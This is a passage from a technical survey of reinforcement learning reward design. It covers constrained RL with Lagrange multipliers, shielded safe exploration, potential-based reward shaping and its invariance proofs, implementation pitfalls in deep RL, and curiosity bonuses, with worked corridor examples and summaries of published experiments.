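If no policy can meet a limit, the multiplier keeps rising. Roy demonstrated this by training an agent for 7.5 million steps under a rule that it never touch the ground, then replacing the rule with a feasible one. By then the multiplier had grown so large that the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. A designer watching the multiplier rise may not know whether the limit is impossible or the agent needs more time.

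Roy's solution was to make the multipliers and the weight of the main reward always add up to 1:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Here z_k is the adjustable number that determines the multiplier for rule k, and the constant a₀ plays the same role for the main reward. This weighting kept training stable even with the impossible rule. But if a₀ is 0 and five rules each have z = 2, the main reward gets only 2.6% of the total weight. An agent with many unmet rules then has little incentive to work on the task, which is why Roy needed the success constraint.

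Goodall and Belardinelli observed a similar failure in discrete control. In one of their gridworlds, an agent has to cross a slippery floor to reach a goal and avoid lava with probability 0.95. Two Lagrangian methods avoided the lava in 96% and 94% of episodes but never reached the goal. Q-learning with a fixed penalty of 10 reached the goal in 99.8% of episodes and was just as safe. The methods differ in more than the penalty, so the multiplier may not have caused the failure, but the result shows that a fixed penalty can be enough when there is only one rule.

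The effect of a multiplier also varied between tasks. In Seaquest, with the rule about surfacing, oxygen and hits, adding a Lagrangian method to the learning algorithm DreamerV3 cut the average score from 2,440 to 706 and nearly doubled the rate of violations. The rule largely describes good play, so the unconstrained agent already had an incentive to follow it. In a continuous-control task where a simulated vehicle must avoid hazards, the same method cut violations by about 80% and the return by only 14%.

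### Limits on a single run

Even a multiplier that settles enforces the limit only on average. An agent that may spend 1% of its time in lava could spend 1% of every episode there, or all of one episode in a hundred and none of the others. If lava would destroy the robot, the designer needs to limit the probability that the robot ever touches it.

Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, enforces such a limit by checking each action before the agent takes it. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to stay safe. For each action the task policy proposes, it estimates the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If that probability is too high, the backup policy chooses the action instead. One way to set the threshold is to split the total allowed risk equally over the steps, so 5% over 100 steps allows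 0.05% per step, but the researchers find equal splits too cautious. They prove that the total risk stays within the limit if the backup policy is safe enough at the start and the estimates are correct.

RECREG's results depend heavily on those estimates. In a small version of Pacman, the agent has to collect food and avoid a ghost with probability 0.99. When RECREG had the exact dynamics, the agent nearly always got the food and was safe in 99.7% of episodes. When it learned the risk directly from experience, the agent still usually got the food but was safe in only 89%. When it first learned a model of the dynamics, the agent was safe in 98% of episodes but got the food in only about 6%. A change in the dynamics after training would make the estimates wrong again.

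Goodall and Belardinelli also tried to speed up learning by shaping the cost according to the automaton's state. One scheme, automated shaping, raises the cost of moving towards a violation. The other, cycle-based shaping, scores each automaton state by its shortest distance from the starting state, which encourages the agent to return there quickly. In a 15 × 15 gridworld, RECREG became slightly unstable and learned a worse policy with automated shaping, but became more stable and learned the best policy with cycle-based shaping. The difference was larger for Q-learning with a fixed penalty, where automated shaping made the agent so cautious that it earned no reward, while cycle-based shaping improved both its safety and its reward.

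The researchers tested this in a single gridworld and report the comparison only as learning curves. Still, the agents failed to learn the best policies, even though automated shaping has the potential-based form, which in theory leaves those policies unchanged. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the Q-learning result to the balance between reward and penalty, which even small changes in the size of the cost can upset.

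## Adding guidance without changing the best policy

Designers often supplement a sparse task reward with rewards for progress. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm did this for an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it". Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The agent earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

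The same fault is easy to produce in the corridor of four squares, where entering G pays 10 and γ is 0.9. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 4 for each step towards G. An agent that walks straight to G collects 4, 4 and 14, for a return of about 18.9. An agent that steps to B and then moves back and forth between B and C forever collects 4, then 4 and 0 repeatedly, for a return of about 22.9, so the best policy under the new reward never enters G.

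A smaller bonus would be safe here, because shuttling yields the higher return only if the bonus exceeds about 2.7. But with γ = 0.99, the limit drops to about 0.2. Raising γ to make the agent look further ahead can therefore bring the fault back, even if the bonus stays the same.

### A bonus that the agent pays back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

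F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. The agent receives credit for arriving in a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving. Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this shaping is also optimal without it, and vice versa. This holds for any potential and any dynamics, subject to a condition on how episodes end.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a run. Over the first three steps, with discounting, they come to

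[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so these terms cancel and the sum after T steps is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to 0. If the run ends, the designer can make it 0 by giving the final state a potential of 0. In both cases, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

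In the corridor, let the potentials of A, B and C be their true values under the best policy (8.1, 9 and 10), and let G have potential 0.

| Step | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 | 0 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| C to G | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| C back to B | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 | −1.9 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71 | −1.71 |
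| Bump into the wall at A | 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81 | −0.81 |

Going straight to G now returns 0. Shuttling between B and C gives a reward of −1.9 on every second step, for a return of −8.1. Both returns are exactly 8.1 lower than without shaping, when going straight returned 8.1 and shuttling returned 0. The agent also no longer needs to look ahead, because every wrong step gets an immediate negative reward and every right step gets 0.

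The shift in return is the same for every policy, so a policy that falls 1 short of the best return without shaping also falls 1 short with it. Klassen points out that shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies too.

The equal shift also means that shaping preserves mistakes in the task reward. In the parcel version of the corridor, leaving the parcel behind returned 8.1 and carrying it returned 7.29. With any potential, even one that credits the agent for holding the parcel, leaving it behind still returns 0.81 more. A designer who wants the parcel delivered has to include delivery in the task reward.

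### Choosing the potentials

Nobody who knew the true values would need to train an agent, but Klassen suggests approximating them. He describes how Ng and colleagues did this for a square grid where each step costs 1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 8 steps away gets −10. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, which makes five stages. After n stages, the potential was

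−((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t,

where t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. With t = 40, an agent that has two flags gets −20. The 0.5 amounts to assuming that the agent is halfway to the next flag.

Potentials also work with a reward machine, because its state is part of the agent's state. For the robot that must fetch a key from the left square before opening the door on the right, we can set the potential to 0.5 for "has key" and 0 for every other machine state. Picking up the key then gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the step back to the middle gives −0.05, and opening the door gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The discounted total is 0.81, the same as without shaping, because the starting state has potential 0. But the robot now receives a reward after its first useful step instead of its third. If the robot could drop the key, it could collect a plain pickup bonus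 repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again. With the potential, dropping the key gives −0.5, which outweighs the 0.45 for picking it up again.

### Whether other bonuses can be safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward can lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP", the Markov decision process that describes the task. A bonus of another form may therefore still be safe in a particular environment, though no other form is safe under all dynamics.

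Potential-based shaping was originally proved to be the only additive form that always preserves the best policies when the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so that any state might follow any other. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, prove that this still holds, with bounded potentials, when the designer has some partial knowledge. A designer might know, for instance, that the environment is a grid without teleportation but not where the walls are. Their condition is that wherever two different next states are possible, there could be separate actions leading to each.

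If the designer knows the dynamics exactly, there are more options. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all of them. A new reward R₂ keeps the same optimal policies if and only if each state can be given a number Ψ(s) such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. E is the average over the possible next states.

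A plain bonus of 2 per step towards G passes this test in the corridor, with Ψ equal to 13.52, 12.8 and 12 in A, B and C, and 0 at G. It is not potential-based, since stepping forward adds 2 and stepping back subtracts nothing. Suppose the entrance to G starts to jam, so that four attempts in five leave the agent in C without a bonus. The best policy under the task reward is still to keep trying. With the bonus, however, shuttling between C and B is worth about 9.5 from C, more than the roughly 8.6 from trying to enter G. The potentials from the table would still preserve the best policy, even though they would no longer equal the true values. This is the main argument for the potential-based form when an agent has to work outside its simulator.

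### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents that keep their Q-values in tables. The first receives potential-based shaping rewards. The second receives none, but starts with the first agent's initial Q-values plus Φ(s) for every action in each state s. The paper shows that if both agents have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

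In the corridor, if the first agent's table starts at 0, the second agent's entries start at 8.1 for both actions in A, 9 for both in B and 10 for both in C. Suppose each agent steps left from B and replaces its old estimate entirely with the new one. The first agent receives −1.71 and lowers its entry from 0 to −1.71. The second receives 0 and lowers its entry from 9 to 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, which is also a drop of 1.71. Both agents now value moving right from B 1.71 more than moving left. The general proof makes the same comparison for every update.

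The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. The agents therefore behave identically if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state. The greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest Q-value, meets this condition, as do the common ways of adding random exploration.

For a table-based learner, then, potential-based shaping can do no more than well-chosen initial Q-values can. Wiewiora recommends setting those values and leaving the reward alone. The equivalence also explains how a potential can slow learning without changing the best policy. He cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal to reach, an agent whose initial Q-values are too low may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once. Polynomial time is enough if the values are too high and the environment is deterministic.

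Suppose the designer gives A, B and C a potential of −20. Every step that stays in the corridor now earns 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. Going straight to G is still best, with a return of 28.1 against 20 for staying in the corridor forever. But if the agent starts with a table of zeros and happens to bump into the wall first, it learns that left earns 2 while its estimate for right is still 0. The greedy choice is then to bump into the wall again, and each repeat raises the estimate for left. Only random exploration gets it out. With potentials of +20, each of these steps earns −2, so whatever the agent has just tried looks worse than what it has not tried, and it moves on to new squares.

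The theorem concerns the best policy, not how close an agent gets to it by the end of training, so Goodall and Belardinelli's over-cautious Q-learning agent does not contradict it.

Continuous state spaces have no table of values to fill in, but Wiewiora expects that shaping may still help there, because the designer can use any function of the state as a potential, even one that the agent's own representation could not express. Bahrpeyma (2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*) also warns against assuming that the equivalence carries over to neural networks, and notes that just shifting the potentials by a constant has affected learning in deep reinforcement learning.

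### Advice about actions

A potential can credit an agent for being in a good state, but people often want to recommend an action. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the potential to pairs of states and actions, so that the shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum still telescopes, but what remains at the start is −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. The shaped Q-value of each action is its true Q-value minus Φ(s, a), so actions in the same state no longer shift by the same amount.

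In B, right has a true Q-value of 9 and left has 7.29. To encourage stepping right, a designer gives right a potential of 5 in every square and left a potential of 0. The shaped Q-values are then 4 for right and 7.29 for left, so a greedy agent goes left even if it has learned them perfectly. To choose correctly, the agent has to add each action's potential back to its shaped Q-value first, which restores the true values of 9 and 7.29.

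The advice has this strange property because it subtracts Φ(s, a) from the agent's reward when the agent takes the action, but adds it on the step before. By the time the agent chooses the action, it has already received the addition, so of the two, only the subtraction can affect its choice.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may also want to revise the guidance as the agent improves. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee extends to potentials that change over time, if each step uses

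F = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s).

Here Φ_k is the potential used when the agent leaves s, and Φ_{k+1} is the one used when it arrives in s′. The next step subtracts the same Φ_{k+1}(s′) that this step added, so the terms cancel as before and leave −Φ₀(s₀). *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts curiosity bonuses, which change as the agent explores, into a potential-based form.

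Bahrpeyma argues that people often read too much into this result. If the potential follows a schedule fixed in advance, the designer only has to add time to the state. If it depends on the agent's own value estimates, the guarantee applies to a much larger process whose state includes those estimates, so it does not show that shaping has preserved the best policies of the original task.

Harutyunyan and colleagues combined both extensions in 2015 so that an adviser could use any reward function at all, such as +1 for each step right or down in a grid. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, trains a second value function alongside the agent's own and uses it as the potential. This function learns from the advice with its sign reversed, so it settles where

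Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a). The left-hand side is the shaping reward, so the agent receives exactly the adviser's advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the best policy stays the same if Φ starts at 0, because the agent then has nothing to add back when it chooses an action.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies an error in this argument. The amount to add back is the current potential Φ_t(s, a). The initial potential, Φ₀, is correct only for the first state and action that the agent visits. If Φ₀ were used in the corridor, advice of 4 for each step right would eventually become a bonus of 4 for each such step. The agent would again do best by shuttling, which the flawed proof had ruled out.

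The experiments in the original paper used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice in a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an adviser who gave +1 for each move away from the goal. They used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next. Over 50 runs, the agent with dynamic advice did not converge to the best policy, even when it began by exploring on half of its steps. It did converge when the researchers corrected the method by adding back the current potential.

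The corrected method failed in another way. When the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the agent learned more slowly than one without advice. Positive advice makes Φ more and more negative as training goes on. The agent's Q-values contain shaping rewards from earlier, when Φ was closer to 0, but the correction uses the latest Φ. It therefore takes away more than the shaping added and discourages the actions the adviser recommended.

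Behboudian and colleagues then proposed leaving the reward alone. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping, the agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only. It still learns Φ from the advice, but uses it only to choose actions, picking the one with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. Since Φ holds the advice with its sign reversed, subtracting Φ favours the recommended actions. Once ξ is 0, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner, and it can find the best policy if it still explores enough to correct any poor behaviour it has learned.

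In the small grid, this agent found the best policy despite the bad advice. With good advice it learned faster than plain Sarsa, both there and in two larger tasks. However, the researchers chose C to suit the advice. In the small grid, the best setting was 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. Somebody who doesn't know whether the advice is good would have to guess, and a long fade-out under bad advice would lengthen training. Still, that seems a better risk than permanently changing the agent's objective.

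### How an episode's ending can break the guarantee

The proof required the final state to have a potential of 0. To see why, add a second exit, H, next to C. Entering H pays 5 and ends the episode, so an agent in C should still choose G. The designer measures progress by distance along the corridor and gives H a potential of 10, the same as C. The rewards from C are now

- for G: 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0
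- for H: 5 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 4.

The shaped reward makes H, the worse exit, look better than G. Entering H adds 9 to the reward for its potential, and the episode ends before a later step can subtract it. If H has a potential of 0, entering it gives 5 − 10 = −5, and G is again the better choice.

Grzes (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a non-zero potential at the end of an episode changes the solution the agent learns. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by defining potentials to be zero in terminal states.

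With discounting, giving every exit the same non-zero potential can still change the best policy, because the agent can often influence when the episode ends. Suppose G and H both have a potential of −20. Entering G then gives 10 − 18 − 10 = −18, while shuttling between C and B forever gives −10, so the agent does best by never finishing. A designer who writes the potential by hand can set it to 0 at the exits. If a neural network learns the potential, its output there may not be 0, so the designer has to replace it with 0.

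A time limit that only interrupts training needs different treatment. If the algorithm includes the estimated value of the last state, as Knox recommends, the potential of that state causes no problem. Shaping lowers this estimate by exactly that potential, which cancels the leftover term in the sum. An algorithm that wrongly treats the interruption as a real ending keeps the term, so the agent earns credit for being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

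### What deep learning software does to the rewards

The γ in the shaping formula has to be the same as the one used in training. Leaving it out, so that the shaping reward is the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), such as the reduction in distance to the goal, can change the best policy. Suppose the potentials are 80, 90 and 100 in A, B and C. Without γ, entering G from C gives 10 − 100 = −90, while moving back and forth between C and B gives −10, 10, −10, 10 and so on, for a discounted return of about −5.3, so the agent stays in the corridor. With γ, moving back and forth returns −100 and entering G still gives −90, so the agent enters G.

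Software may also alter the rewards before the agent learns from them, for example by clipping them to between −1 and 1. If A, B and C have potentials of 0, 5 and 20, then without clipping, entering G from C gives a return of −10 and shuttling gives −20. With clipping, entering G gives −1, while shuttling gives rewards of −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, for a return of about −0.5. Shuttling now has the higher return because clipping reduces the positive and negative shaping rewards by different amounts.

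Normalisation, which divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, causes a milder version of this problem. Dividing by a constant would be harmless, but the estimate changes during training, so a credit and its later repayment may be divided by different numbers. Bahrpeyma warns that normalising the combined reward can also alter the balance between the task reward and the shaping, and suggests monitoring, and perhaps normalising, the two separately.

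The theorem also assumes a single agent that sees the full state. For agents that see only part of the state, researchers have built potentials from the agents' beliefs about the full state. When several agents learn together, the guarantee instead concerns Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko showed that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, but this does not determine which one the agents will reach.

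Many deep learning algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, which causes problems if the potential changes. Suppose the buffer holds steps stored when the potentials of A, B and C were 8.1, 9 and 10, and all three have since doubled. A program that updates only the potential of the arrival state would give 0.9 × 20 − 9 = 9 for the step from B to C and 0.9 × 18 − 10 = 6.2 for the step back. Entering G from C would still give 0. The agent would again learn to shuttle between B and C, now receiving a bonus in both directions.

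Bahrpeyma compares two consistent ways to handle stored rewards when the potential changes. The program can keep each reward as it was, which preserves the cancellation along the original run but mixes shaping from many different potentials in the training data. Or it can recompute both potentials for every stored step, which gives proper potential-based shaping under the current potential, but the values the agent is trying to learn then change whenever the potential does. Freezing the potential for a while and emptying the buffer before each change reduces both problems but discards experience. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that shows which option works best.

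Algorithms that sum rewards over several steps before each update need the same care, because every step in the sum must have its own matching pair of potentials. If the potential comes from the value function that the agent is learning, that function also affects the rewards that train it, which creates a feedback loop. Researchers have analysed this loop for value functions stored in tables, but Bahrpeyma notes that the results do not cover neural networks trained on replayed data. A potential fixed before training avoids both the loop and the problems with the replay buffer.

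## How much shaping helps in discrete and in continuous control

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell guarantees that potential-based shaping is safe, but not that it speeds up learning.

### Shortening the wait for feedback

In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) explain the benefit of shaping in terms of the reward horizon, the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state that the best policy can reach, looking H steps ahead is enough to find the best next action. The returns within those H steps must also not be too noisy compared with the difference between the best policy and the next-best one.

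In the corridor of four squares, the reward horizon is 3, because an agent in A gets no reward before its third step. If the potentials are the true values, every step gives accurate feedback immediately, so the horizon is 1. The difference grows quickly with distance. If the goal is 20 steps away, an agent that compares whole sequences of moves must try about a million of them. With a horizon of 1, it only has to compare two actions in each of 20 squares.

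Laud and DeJong built an algorithm on this idea that finds the best action for one state at a time by trying every policy within the horizon. Its learning time grows exponentially with the horizon. It also depends on the size of the critical region, the set of states that a near-optimal policy is likely to visit, but not on the total number of states. A potential that shortens the horizon can therefore greatly reduce the experience needed, even in a very large environment.

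The bound applies only to this algorithm, so the researchers also tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker. Each episode lasted about 30 actions, and the aim was to walk as far as possible. They used the best shaping function from their earlier work and varied only how often the agent received the shaping reward. One agent received it after every action, while others received the average over 5 or 15 actions at the end of each interval. Averaged over ten runs, the agents first walked 11 metres after 1,400 episodes with shaping after every action, 2,700 with shaping every 5 actions, 4,500 with shaping every 15 actions, and 7,000 without shaping.

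The three shaped agents received guidance from the same function, so the differences between them come from its timing. The fivefold gain over no shaping is less general because the researchers already knew that this function worked well. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that a shorter reward horizon sped up learning in a gridworld with random transitions.

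*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Littman and co-authors, 2022) recommends rewards that shorten the horizon and also widen the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the others. Potential-based shaping can shorten the horizon but can't widen the gap. In B, the action gap is 9 − 7.29 = 1.71, and subtracting the same potential from both Q-values leaves it at 1.71. To widen the gap, a designer has to change the task reward, which again risks changing which policy is best.

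### Ruling out parts of the environment

An agent can also explore systematically, by giving itself a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. Gupta and colleagues argue that practitioners often prefer shaping to such methods because a designer often knows that large parts of the environment are irrelevant, whereas a general exploration method may have to visit every state at least once.

The UCBVI algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. It adds a bonus that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of this count, so the agent overestimates unfamiliar actions and tries them. In a modified version, the designer supplies an estimate Ṽ of each state's best value, and the true best value must be at most β times this estimate. The algorithm uses Ṽ to scale the exploration bonuses and caps its value estimates at βṼ.

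Suppose the best achievable value for an agent in the middle of a maze is 0.6. If βṼ limits the value of going right to 0.4, then going right cannot be best. After a limited number of attempts, the agent stops going right and never explores the rooms beyond. The number of attempts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two values, so raising the limit to 0.5 would halve the gap and allow up to four times as many attempts.

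Gupta and colleagues express the gain as a bound on regret, the total return that the agent loses during training by not following the best policy. The leading term is proportional to

H β Ṽ_max √(S_eff A T),

where H is here the length of an episode, Ṽ_max the largest estimate, S_eff the number of states that the estimates do not rule out, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. Ruling out half of the states therefore reduces this term by only 29%. Ruling out 99% reduces it by a factor of ten. The estimates also replace a second factor of H with βṼ_max, which helps when episodes are long but returns are small.

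The proof requires a finite number of states and rewards between 0 and 1, and the same square at two different times counts as two states. It doesn't directly cover potential-based shaping, because the designer's estimates are used in the bonuses and the cut-off, not as an added reward.

In simulated mazes with a reward of 1 at the goal, the modified algorithm learned faster than UCBVI. The cut-off generally contributed more than the scaled bonuses. The gain was large in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and one side is irrelevant, but much smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads towards the goal anyway. Inaccurate estimates slowed learning considerably in the corridors, where there are few routes to the goal, but did little harm in an open grid until they became very poor.

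### Why adding a constant to the potential matters

Adding the same number to a good potential at every non-terminal state changes neither how it ranks those states nor the best policy. But Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this can determine whether the agent learns within its training budget.

They consider the first updates of a Q-learning agent whose guesses all start at Q₀. The update moves the guess for an action towards R + γQ₀, where R is the reward including shaping. The guess therefore rises if

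R > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls if R is smaller. A greedy agent repeats an action whose value has just risen and turns to others when the value falls. Ideally, then, steps to a higher potential give a reward above this threshold and all other steps give one at or below it.

A step cost can prevent this. With a cost of 1 per step, Q₀ = 0 and potentials between 0 and 1, even a good step earns a negative reward, so the agent turns away from it. Adding a constant c to the potentials changes each reward by γc − c. With γ = 0.95, a constant of −20 adds 1 to every non-terminal step and cancels the cost. In general, the reward should shift by

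b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

where r is the usual task reward per step. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a designer with a table of Q-values could change the starting guesses instead. That is harder with a neural network, whose starting values vary from state to state.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on a square grid, with a potential based on the distance to the goal. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, they tried starting guesses of −1, 0 and 1, which require shifts of only −0.05, 0 and 0.05 per step. In each case, only the agents with the matching shift reached the best policy within 250,000 steps, although every agent had the same ranking of states.

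When they used a reward of −1 per step instead, again only the matching shift helped, but some of the five runs learned very quickly and others never learned. The constant of −20 adds 20 to the reward for any ending, because the final potential is 0. The researchers treated the 250-step time limit as an ending, so some agents learned to return to wherever an earlier episode had run out of time. Treating the limit as an interruption, as Knox advises, should avoid this failure. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, also warn that finite episodes bias potential-based shaping.

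The approach also worked on two tasks with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns a reward of 1 per step. The potential increased as the pole became more upright. With a shift of zero or below, the agents learned faster and better than without shaping. With a positive shift, their performance stayed close to zero. This is likely because a shift of +1 with γ = 0.99 means subtracting 100 from the potentials, which adds 100 to the reward for letting the pole fall.

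In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a penalty of 1 per step. The potential was the car's speed. Agents solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and a shift of 1, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best policies. Both experiments used ten runs per setting.

### Small steps with the wrong sign

A shaping reward can be negative even when the agent makes progress. If a step raises the potential from Φ(s) to Φ(s) + δ, the shaping reward is γ(Φ(s) + δ) − Φ(s). For a positive potential, this is below zero whenever

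δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ.

With γ = 0.99, a robot arm at a potential of 50 gets a shaping reward of about −0.2 for moving 0.3 towards the goal, −0.5 for standing still and about −0.8 for moving 0.3 away. These rewards are in the right order, so the best policy doesn't change. But if the agent's value estimates start at 0, its first movement towards the goal looks worse than any action it has not tried. With negative potentials, small steps away from the goal can earn a positive reward.

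On a grid, the designer knows the smallest possible step and can choose the potentials to suit it. Müller and Kudenko make the potential grow exponentially, so the step needed for a positive reward is the same everywhere. Their potential is 32 raised to the power of the agent's progress, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal. On a 25 × 25 grid, each good step adds 1/48, or about 0.021, to the progress. With γ = 0.95 and guesses of 0, a step must add at least 0.015 to get a positive reward, so every good step before the goal gets one. With a linear potential, good steps would get a negative reward once the agent had covered 40% of the way.

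No choice of potential fully solves this in continuous control, because an arm can always move by a smaller amount. Halving the time step halves the progress per step, so more good movements get a shaping reward with the wrong sign if the designer leaves γ at 0.99. Replacing γ with its square root, as in Knox's driving example, also halves the progress needed for the right sign, so the problem gets no worse.

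### Using the agent's own estimates as the potential

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, replace the unknown true values with the agent's current estimates. Their potential is

Φ(s) = η V(s),

where V(s) is the latest estimate and η sets the strength of the shaping. The designer has to choose only one number, and the change takes one line of code in many existing algorithms.

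Such a potential cannot help an agent find its first reward. In the corridor, if all estimates start at 0, the potentials are also 0 until the agent enters G by chance. After that, shaping can spread the information faster.

Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the method converges for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is only about 0.005, but their game experiments used values from 0.5 to 10, so the proof doesn't explain those results. In a 7 × 7 grid with γ = 0.8, they found the best η at about three times the proven limit, where the values converged in about 20% fewer updates. Those updates used the exact dynamics, so the method saved computation rather than experience.

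The largest test covered 40 Atari games, with DQN and five runs per setting. Compared with no shaping, the best positive η improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled it in five. Shaping lowered the score in six games. The median score across games rose from about 45% to 60% of human level.

These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers tried six positive values of η and reported the best result for each game from the same runs they used to choose the value, while the unshaped agent had only one setting. Even if none of the six values had any effect, the best would score about 1.3 standard errors above their average by luck. Results from one value used for all games are more convincing than results from a value chosen for each game, and a shared value of about 2 worked best overall.

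A higher effective learning rate may also explain the gain. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that, in a simpler learning algorithm, their shaping has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. With η = 2, the learning rate would triple. The proof does not cover DQN, but comparing the shaped agent with an unshaped one at several learning rates would show how much of the improvement comes from faster updates.

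For continuous control, the researchers used Pendulum, in which the agent applies a torque to swing a pendulum upright. Since the algorithm could not compare every torque, they computed V(s) from the action the policy proposed. Over 20 runs per setting, shaping improved learning across a wide range of positive η, while negative values made it worse.

In the Atari tests, a potential computed from the network's latest values worked far better than one computed from the copy that DQN updates less often for stability. The researchers had expected the opposite. According to Bahrpeyma, how the learner's stability relates to the speed at which a shaping reward changes is still an open question.

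### When curiosity becomes the goal

Some tasks give so little reward that neither a good potential nor the agent's own estimates are available. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent has to climb ladders and avoid enemies for a long time before it scores. Researchers often add a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar situations in such tasks. In random network distillation (RND), one neural network learns to predict the output of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. The first network's prediction error serves as the bonus, because the error is larger in states unlike those it has trained on.

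Curiosity bonuses can change the best policy. For example, an agent might earn a bonus of 1 for every step that ends in square A of the corridor, where a television shows random noise. The bonus doesn't fade because the noise never becomes predictable. Staying in A forever returns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while walking to G returns 8.1. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND agents similarly seek out risky situations, a behavior known as "dancing with skulls".

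Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several corrections on this game in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. The earlier method for converting curiosity bonuses into a potential-based form subtracts all of an episode's bonuses at its last step. Because this final penalty is discounted, it has to grow with the length of the episode to cancel the bonuses. With γ = 0.99, offsetting a discounted bonus total of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of about 23,000. The agents trained this way never scored, though the researchers ran each version only once.

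Subtracting each bonus after a short delay avoids the huge penalty. But even with a delay of one step, the best delay found, agents scored significantly less than those with an uncorrected RND bonus. Behboudian and colleagues' approach of fading out the bonus did well at first, but scores fell as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and did not recover. The curiosity bonus therefore seems to remain useful in this game well after the first discoveries.

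Forbes and colleagues' own method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when it would alter which actions look best. It keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. If an action is worse than the current policy on the task reward, ADOPS reduces its bonus until the action is also worse in total. It raises the bonus of an action that is good for the task but would otherwise look bad.

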